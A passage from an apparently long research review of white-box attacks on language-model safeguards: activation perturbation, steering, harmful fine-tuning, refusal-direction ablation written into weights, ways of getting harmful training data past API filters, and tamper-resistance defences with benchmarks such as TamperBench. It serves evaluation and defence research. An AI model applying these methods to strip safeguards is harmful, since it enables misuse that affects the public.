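Gu and colleagues describe the disturbances as minor, but they rescale each one to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to, which also makes it the same length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusals often fail under a large random disturbance, but weaker evidence that a slight one would be enough.

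A second version of the attack replaces the random numbers with the signs of a gradient, computed to target a harmful opening to the answer. At the best layer, this raised the success rate from 41% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 45% to 74% on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient version did slightly worse than random numbers. Unlike the random version, it needs a target text.

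Gu and colleagues also combined the random attack with gradient-optimised prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the success rate was 14% with the prompts alone and 93% with both. But the random attack alone had reached 92% in the main test, so the prompts seem to have added little.

### Weak layers and a proposed fix

The most vulnerable layer varied between models. It was a late layer in the base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and nearer the middle in the safety-trained versions. Several models had more than one weak region. Requests that succeeded at one layer tended to succeed at many others.

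An earlier version of the study, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), emphasised "fragile layers" as targets for a defence. The 2026 version argues that weakness is spread through the model and can move between layers. Testers who attack only one layer, even the one that was weakest last time, can therefore miss a serious failure.

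The team collected 4,862 successful attacks from eight models into a benchmark called ASABench. Each entry records the request, the layer, the original safe answer and the harmful answer that replaced it. The team included an attack if the judge rated the original answer safe and the replacement unsafe, so the judge's errors carry over into the benchmark.

A defence called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training uses 60% of the entries to fine-tune a model to give its original safe answer while a random disturbance is present at a vulnerable layer. The training lasts only 20 steps. It then averages the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights as much influence as possible (up to half) without lowering accuracy on a common-sense benchmark by more than five percentage points.

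On the remaining 40% of the entries, the success rate at the weakest layer fell in all six models they trained:

- It fell from 60% to 28% on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 36% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.
- On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it fell only from 35% to 30%.

Scores on a school mathematics benchmark fell by one to five points in five models and rose in the sixth. The improvement extended to layers that the training had not targeted, but a different layer often became the weakest. Gu and colleagues warn that repairs of this kind could become a game of "whack-a-mole". The models were also tested with the same kind of random disturbance used in their training, so the results do not show that they would resist an optimised attack.

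### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers can also steer their own products by changing the model's activations, for example to make it more helpful or write in a particular format. Users of such a product cannot change the activations themselves, but their prompts go to the steered model.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested whether this weakens safety. They built two steering directions from harmless data and applied them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B:

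- A compliance direction came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply.
- A format direction came from 400 pairs of requests, with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format.

Both kinds of steering had the effect a developer would want. Compliance steering cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. To set the strength of compliance steering, Xiong and colleagues looked for the level at which Llama 3 8B's ordinary answers matched the unsteered model's in quality.

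Both kinds of steering also made the models less safe. On 400 undisguised harmful requests, compliance steering raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is more surprising because a data format has no obvious connection to safety, whereas the compliance direction was constructed as the reverse of a refusal direction.

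Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. Against Llama 2 7B, an automated attack that combines several persuasion strategies succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues tested them on only 50 requests. One of them, PAIR, went from 10% to 14% with JSON steering, a difference of two requests.

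As an explanation, Xiong and colleagues report that steering changed the models' token probabilities most at the start of a reply, where a refusal normally begins. This fits the earlier evidence about shallow refusals. If a safeguard inside the model triggers when a score *w*·*h* passes some threshold, adding λ*v* to the activation *h* changes the score by λ(*w*·*v*), and a large enough negative change stops the safeguard from triggering. In a two-dimensional plot of one late layer of Llama 3 8B, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless requests' side under either kind of steering. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such plots distort distances, so the percentage is only illustrative.

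They also tried a partial remedy: building the compliance direction from 50 harmless instructions with willing replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate for undisguised harmful requests from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4% in that experiment. The persuasion attack's success rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% for the unsteered model. The steered model still refused fewer harmless requests than the unsteered model.

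Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers test the steered version before release, and again whenever they change the steering direction, layers or strength. Ordinary prompt tests can detect the problem, as theirs did, but only if testers run them on the version that users will get.

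## How do fine-tuning and weight editing work as tests?

An attack on a model's weights produces a new model, which testers can save, copy and test in the same way as the original. To interpret the results, they need to know what the attack did. It may have removed refusals, so that the model now gives answers it was already able to give. It may have restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, or added a capability the model never had.

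If the attack added a capability, the result depends heavily on the attacker's training data. Testers may still want that result for an open-weight model, and OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning for this purpose. But harmful fine-tuning often just removes refusals from a model that already has the knowledge, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* argues.

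Testers can partly separate these effects by choosing what to train on. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reason that if a model has really lost a capability, training it on unrelated data should not bring the capability back. They tried this on two defences that were supposed to remove harmful information:

- RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's harmful answers.
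- TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) had lowered a model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 25%, the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on biology text that the model was supposed to retain largely restored the score.

In both cases, most of the information must still have been in the model.

### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A single 4096-by-4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. The usual training methods also store running averages of each trained weight's gradient and squared gradient, which takes a lot of memory.

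Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. As *LoRA* (2021) describes, the original matrix *W* stays frozen and training adjusts only a correction to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, *B* has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they contain 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Training then needs running averages only for those numbers, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as a main reason for using LoRA on language models. After training, the attacker can add *BA* to *W* to get a model with the same size and speed as the original.

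The correction can change *W* in at most 16 independent directions, but this limit seems to weaken the attack very little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of tampering attacks, reports an average StrongREJECT score of 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 after LoRA.

### Harmful and harmless training data

A harmful training set pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Fine-tuning on this set raises the probability of each token in those answers, and it also makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that were not in the set.

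Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an API may have to get the data past the developer's filters, while someone who has the weights can train on harmful data without disguising it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes two ways researchers have gotten past such filters. One encodes the harmful requests and answers so that each example looks harmless. The other uses only harmless requests, with answers that first refuse and then comply, so that the model learns to continue past a refusal.

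Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this for commonly used training sets, although the effect was smaller than with harmful data. In TamperBench, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on passages from books produced an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 under malicious attacks. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to its own documents.

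Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning can undo safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the shallowness of safety training, described earlier, and adds that safety may depend on a small share of the weights, so a modest change to those weights can undo it. The review also includes the idea that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their earlier behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals, which would also explain why refusals can be easy to recover.

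*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers why training on an unrelated task would affect safety at all. It argues that the first steps may leave safety almost unchanged, but that curvature in the task's loss bends later steps towards weights that matter for safety. A loss with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the effect:

loss = *a* + *ab*

Suppose safety depends only on *b*, and both weights start at 0. The slope of the loss with respect to *b* equals *a*, which starts at zero, so the first step, of size 0.1, changes only *a*, to −0.1. The slope with respect to *b* is now −0.1, and the next step moves *b* to 0.01. Checking that the first gradient doesn't affect safety therefore doesn't guarantee that later steps won't.

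The choice of harmless examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* cites work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones and found that fine-tuning on them degraded safety. A test that uses only one harmless dataset can therefore miss damage that another would cause.

### Editing weights without training

Pruning is the simplest kind of weight editing. The attacker estimates which weights matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers, and sets them to zero. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing some neurons or low-rank components of the weights was enough to strip out safeguards.

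An attacker can also remove a refusal direction from the weights permanently. In matrix form, the ablation described in the previous section multiplies an activation by (*I* − *rr*ᵀ), where *r* is the refusal direction, with length 1, and *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose a matrix *W* turns its input *x* into an output *Wx*, which it adds to the residual stream. Ablating that output gives:

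(*I* − *rr*ᵀ)(*Wx*) = ((*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*)*x*

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on the prompt, so the attacker can calculate it once and save it as the new matrix:

*W′* = (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*

The output of *W′* has no component along *r* for any input, because *r*ᵀ*W′* = *r*ᵀ*W* − (*r*ᵀ*r*)*r*ᵀ*W* = 0. If the attacker edits everything that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, nothing can write along *r*, and the edited model behaves like the original with *r* ablated at every layer.

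For the direction *r* = (1, 1)/√2 from the earlier example, *I* − *rr*ᵀ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If *W* produces (3, 1) for some input, *W′* produces (1, −1), the same result as run-time ablation. The edited model needs no special software, so anyone who downloads it gets a model with the refusal direction already removed.

This kind of editing is a useful check on defences designed to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports a test of a variant that edits one layer at a time, with adjustable strength, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and versions of it protected by TAR and by SEAM. SEAM makes gradient steps towards harmful answers damage ordinary answers. The table gives success rates on one set of harmful requests.

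| Model | No attack | One edit, chosen on separate prompts | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | Not reported | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |

Repeated attempts explain only a small part of SEAM's failure, since one well-chosen edit worked on 58% of requests. TAR did much better here, and its 26% failure rate depended on many tries. The contrast shows why *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. SEAM is meant to make harmful training backfire, but weight editing does not involve training.

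### TamperBench

Most studies of tampering use their own attacks, datasets and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only had pretraining. Others were post-trained to follow instructions, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

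Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful remaining trial. The exception was an embedding-space attack, which they ran with one published configuration because each run used seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

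Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the average over all 21 models for the six attacks that fine-tune on harmful data.

| Attack | Harmful training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Framed as serving a legitimate purpose | 0.84 |
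| Full fine-tuning | Plain requests and answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Plain requests and answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Combined with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Translated into French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Combined with a neutral description of the setting | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply when a harmful request comes with a particular jailbreak. The competing-objectives version was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models, but on average it was only slightly more severe than plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless text, both full and LoRA, still raised harmfulness. The embedding-space attack had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

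Post-training had opposite effects in two of the families. Under malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than their base versions. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful than the base models, especially at 1 billion parameters. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused equally often after tampering, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training can therefore make a tampered model more dangerous by making it better at following instructions.

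Small models scored low for a similar reason. Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller model gave worse answers, so it averaged 0.76 compared with 0.84 for the larger one.

A second judge reproduced the opposite trends in Qwen3 and Llama 3 but gave lower scores overall. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.76 under malicious attacks, instead of 0.85. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any exact threshold, including 0.74.

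The added defences made little difference. One of them, CRL, trains a model to cluster its internal representations of harmful requests. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but gave no protection under malicious attacks. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%.

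Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters each, using the default settings from the original papers. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Smaller trials on larger models gave similar results. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter versions had scored 0.81 and 0.83 in the main test. The larger models' size clearly did not protect them, but the comparison does not show that they are easier to tamper with, because the main test used a different and larger training set.

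### The limit on lost ability

Fine-tuning, like steering that is too strong, can ruin a model while raising its harmfulness score. Qwen3-8B originally scored 59% on MMLU-Pro. When Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful full fine-tuning run without limiting how much ability the model could lose, the resulting model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. A model that damaged would probably be little use to anyone planning real harm.

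With the 10% limit, an attack on Qwen3-8B had to leave it with a score of at least 53%. This excludes the ruined version and gives a better estimate of what a competent attacker could obtain. The limit also matters for defences such as SEAM, which are meant to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm. A test that didn't measure ability could count such a defence as a failure even when it worked.

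Still, some attackers would accept a loss larger than the 10% limit. Raising the limit to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The limit is also relative to each model's score before the attack. For the TAR model, that means keeping a score of about 16%, so an attack can meet the limit and still leave a model that performs poorly.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so testers worried about biological misuse should measure those skills directly.

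### Why defences have looked stronger than they are

Many tamper-resistance defences simulate an attack during training. They combine two goals:

training loss = *L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ′*)

*L* measures how well the released model, with weights *θ*, stays safe and useful. *R* is a penalty for how badly the defence fails at *θ′*, the weights after a simulated attack, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts. The defence may work well against attacks like the simulated one but poorly against others.

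TAR uses this approach. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and they tested it against 28 attack configurations. Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, five times each with different random seeds. In the original tests, two of the three had failed completely and one had raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from about 25% to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. An attacker can rerun an attack and keep the best result, so the best run is a fairer measure here than a single run.

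Other details of the attacks also turned out to matter:

- The original test of RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the best of five runs at two of the three training speeds was almost as harmful as the same attack on the undefended model.
- Fine-tuning the TAR model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model. Beginning with smaller steps made the attack succeed consistently.
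- The first public TAR model scored near guessing on WMDP-Bio in the standard format but above 45% when the questions were in an ordinary chat format. This required no tampering at all. A later version fixed the problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averaging results across attacks can hide the most important failures, because an attacker would choose an attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that LoRA largely broke TAR, but LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 configurations. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%.

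TamperBench directly compares weak and strong attacks. The weak attack ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength LoRA attack, none of the defended models in the comparison scored below 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful when a little harmful material gets into ordinary training data, but it would not stop someone who set out to remove the safeguards.

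An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. The model became more harmful in every run, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest speed, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

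The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some defences failed more than others. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr 7B's score below 0.07 throughout, but it had lowered the model's accuracy on general tests from 66% to 43% before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B, the VAA model's harmfulness rose as its accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, so the attacker got a less capable model. Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and a single harmful dataset. They note that VAA might fail on Zephyr if the attack continued.

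These results are good evidence against relying on a fixed number of steps. Testers should plot harmfulness and ability as training continues, and run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. They should also adapt the attack to the defence. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a defence that distorts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, and reports that the attack success rate returned to 65% once the attacker re-estimated that direction.

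### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is more ambitious, because it is meant to prevent the model from ever learning the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper resistance into open-weight models. In principle, an attacker should then have to teach the model the material instead of just uncovering knowledge it already has.

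Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much of the measured resistance comes from the filtering. They used the fact that attackers can rescale some of a model's weights without changing its answers. Suppose an output depends on the product *ab*. A gradient step changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*, so the product changes roughly in proportion to *a*² + *b*². When both weights are 1, this sum is 2. When *a* is 4 and *b* is ¼, the product is still 1 but the sum is about 16, so the same step size changes the product about eight times as much.

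Rosati and colleagues rescaled the attention weights of the filtered Deep Ignorance model in this way, then fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions. The table gives accuracy after 293 gradient steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling eliminated the difference on the training questions and more than half of it on the others. Scores on the other questions (second column) are the better measure of usable knowledge, since a model can memorise the questions it trains on. A six-point gap remained on those questions, although three runs are too few to measure it precisely. Filtering may still have made the knowledge harder to acquire, but much of the apparent resistance depended on how the model's weights were scaled.

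Even a model that really lacks some knowledge may be able to use it when a prompt supplies it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that prompts can reintroduce removed knowledge to models that are good at learning from context. A complete test would therefore include both tampering and prompts that contain relevant documents.

Developers who keep a model's weights private can also repair a safeguard after fine-tuning. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning weakened the effect of their unlearning method, as it does with other methods, but that they could often restore it with little compute by saving the weight change from unlearning and applying it again. A company could do this after every job on its fine-tuning API, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

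## Do white-box results tell us which prompt attacks will succeed?

Testers who break a model by changing its internals could draw three conclusions about prompts. They could treat the result as proof that some prompt would also work. They could treat it as a prediction, on the view that models that are easy to break by tampering also tend to be easy to break with prompts. Or they could treat it as a cautious upper estimate and assume that no prompt attack will do better than the tampering did.

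These conclusions need different evidence. A single model that tampering can break but no prompt can would refute the claim that successful tampering proves some prompt would also succeed. For tampering scores to predict prompt-attack scores, the two must rise and fall together across many models. For the tampering score to serve as an upper estimate, it only has to be at least as high as the prompt-attack score nearly all the time. The available evidence does not support treating tampering as proof. It supports prediction in a narrow setting, and an upper estimate for most of the prompt attacks in the main experiment.

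### Sixty-five versions of one model

Most of the evidence for prediction and for upper estimates comes from Che and colleagues. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training. With a published TAR model, this gave them 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways:

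- The five input-space attacks were two gradient-guided searches for a string of tokens, a search guided by how predictable the text is to the model, an adapted version of PAIR, and a hand-written prompt.
- The six tampering attacks were a disturbance to the embeddings, a disturbance to the activations at one layer, pruning 15% of the weights, LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

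Each attack had to be universal, meaning the same string, disturbance or set of weight changes had to work on every question. An attack tailored to a single question could force the model to output the right letter, which would reveal nothing about its knowledge.

Some of the models had forgotten very little, and others had lost much of their general ability. Che and colleagues therefore gave each one an unlearning score:

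unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The original model scores 0. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the highest-scoring version from each method.

| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
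|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

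Tampering recovered more accuracy than prompting did from every unlearned model in the table. GradDiff and TAR scored poorly because their models' text was often not fluent. The other six methods left their models useful, and tampering restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy to each.

For six of the eight methods, fine-tuning for a single gradient step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Like the earlier tests that fine-tuned models on harmless data, this suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning runs took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the one-step result.

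Tampering also needed less computation. The best-known gradient-guided prompt search used at least 5,120 forward passes to build an attack, while the two disturbance attacks used 600 each.

### How closely the scores agree

Four of the tampering attacks tended to do well on the same models as the prompt attacks: perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. None trains the model on biology.

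Che and colleagues also looked for common patterns across all 11 attacks. They tabulated how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, then used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be mixed in different amounts to approximate the table. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three patterns would have explained only about 27%.

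Che and colleagues take this to suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. But the 89% is weaker evidence of a link between tampering and prompt attacks than it seems. The prompt attacks' success rates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so a single pattern can account for most of the variation across the five prompt attacks. The most important pattern mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were more varied and generally weaker, and in an appendix Che and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of attack work through different mechanisms.

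Some of the agreement may also come from how Che and colleagues measured success. Suppose an early version of a model still scores 65% on WMDP-Bio and a later version scores 25%. Even the original model reached only 75% under attack, so an attack can add up to about 10 points to the early version's score and 50 to the later version's. Any two attacks that recover knowledge will therefore tend to show larger gains on the later version, even if they work in unrelated ways. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, which should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

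The 65 models are also closer to eight or nine separate cases, because they all come from the same original model and the eight versions saved during each training run are closely related. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points are not independent and do not use their *p*-values as formal tests.

### Predicting the worst prompt attack

An evaluator who has already tried several prompt attacks needs to know whether tampering would add any information. To test this, Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict the best prompt attack's success from the results of some attacks. For each regression, they held out all the models from one unlearning method, then tested the regression on those models. They also left out one prompt attack at a time to simulate an attack the evaluator doesn't have.

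With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Allowing tampering attacks raised *R*², the share of variation that the regression explains, by between 0.05 and 0.1 across different numbers of predictors.

Part of this gain may be due to chance, because Che and colleagues report the best combination of predictors in each case. With five prompt attacks, there are five ways to choose four. Adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330, including the original five. The best of the 330 combinations can't be worse than the best of the original five, and the extra combinations give many more chances for one to do better by luck.

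For the same reason, it means little that the five best combinations of three attacks all included a tampering attack, since more than 90% of randomly chosen combinations would include one too.

Che and colleagues argue that their estimate is probably too low. The two most effective prompt attacks in their experiment had a correlation of 0.88, so an evaluator who had one could predict the other fairly well without tampering. A new attack might be much less like the known ones. Their argument is plausible, but it needs to be tested with less similar attacks. Adding tampering results did not consistently help when predicting the average prompt attack rather than the worst one.

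The team did run one test of this kind, in which some members affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an attack that the rest of the team could not see. Tampering scores predicted this attack's success less well than that of the other prompt attacks, though scores from pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still clearly correlated with it.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict results on the institute's own test of hazardous biology skills. They first used ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, then checked whether tampering scores could explain what was left over. Apart from pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning, the tampering attacks correlated only weakly with the remainder. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks. This is a serious limit for a developer who wants to use one benchmark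 to anticipate many kinds of misuse.

### Refusals are a separate case

Unlearning and refusal training suppress answers in different ways, so a correlation found for one may not hold for the other. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five original prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to show whether one exists.

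Tampering scores did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. But this result comes from the same nine models, so it is also weak evidence.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They ran six prompt attacks on 33 open models, trying 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any prompt worked. They then checked how well these results could be predicted by three tests that take little compute: an embedding-space attack, a prefill, and the plain request with no attack.

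Across model families, rank correlations with the full set of prompt attacks were 0.90 for the embedding-space attack, 0.79 for the prefill and 0.94 for the plain request. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order.) Few models answered many plain requests, but small differences in how often they did so predicted well which models would resist the full set of attacks.

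The embedding-space attack ranked models better than plain requests did when testers used fewer than 50 requests, because a robust model may answer none of a small set of plain requests. Its results also had a more nearly linear relationship with the prompt attacks' success rates, so they are more useful for estimating how often those attacks will succeed, and not just which model is weaker. The attack took about five seconds per request, while the full set of prompt attacks took about 29 minutes.

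So white-box access can produce useful predictions about refusals, but testers can get many of the same predictions by asking harmful questions directly and counting how often the model answers. Beyer and colleagues tested small models, several of which were versions of Llama 3 8B they trained themselves, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current products. Still, a study that claims tampering predicts jailbreaks should show that it predicts them better than plain requests do.

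### Tampering as a cautious upper estimate

The evidence for an upper estimate looks stronger. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. It matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's undisclosed attack on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning also beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine refusal models. The exception had been trained to comply with everything, so it had few refusals left to remove.

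In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues from the 64-of-65 result that a cautious evaluator should use fine-tuning attacks even on closed models, because they give a conservative estimate of what a jailbreak could achieve. He also suggests that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. Such a case would rely on the safety-margin argument described earlier.

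Most of the attacks that are useful for prediction are not useful for setting an upper estimate of the danger. An upper estimate requires an attack that is nearly always stronger than any prompt, and milder forms of tampering, such as the embedding-space attack that Hossain and colleagues ran, often don't meet that standard. Such an attack may still help identify which models are weak, but an evaluator who used its score as an upper estimate could badly underestimate the danger.

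Even fine-tuning isn't always stronger than prompt attacks. On the original Llama model, which was not one of the 65, the best prompt attack reached 75% on WMDP-Bio and the best tampering attack 71%. Cascade is a more serious problem for the upper estimate, because tampering scores on the refusal models correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed them. This may be partly because the tampering tests used a single turn of conversation, while Cascade used several. An evaluator could try to correct for this by also running multi-turn attacks on the fine-tuned model. But the Cascade result shows that the 64 of 65 figure depended on which prompt attacks Che and colleagues had chosen.

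The estimate can also be very loose. For representation rerouting, the method with the highest unlearning score, the best prompt attack reached 28% and the best tampering attack 66%. For a model available only through a chat interface, 66% would greatly overstate what the known prompt attacks could achieve. A better prompt attack might close some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

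Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly every case, so it also provided little information about individual models. An evaluator who skipped the tampering tests and assumed that an attacker could always restore the original 70% accuracy would still have set a ceiling above the best prompt attack for all eight unlearned models in the table. The tampering tests would help distinguish between models only if they gave a low ceiling for some of them.

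The safety case that Casper describes would depend on models with a low ceiling, and the experiment contains very few. TAR is the only method in the table that largely withstood tampering, with 36% after the best tampering attack and 29% after the best prompt attack. Those figures fit the idea that a model which resists fine-tuning will also resist prompts. But TAR's models could hardly write fluent text, so they are a poor guide to a capable product. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to try prompt attacks on useful models that survive strong fine-tuning attacks. The earlier evidence on defences suggests that such models are hard to find.

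### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) makes the main argument against inferring too much from white-box results. It proves that almost certainly no prompt can give a model the same activations that steering gives it.

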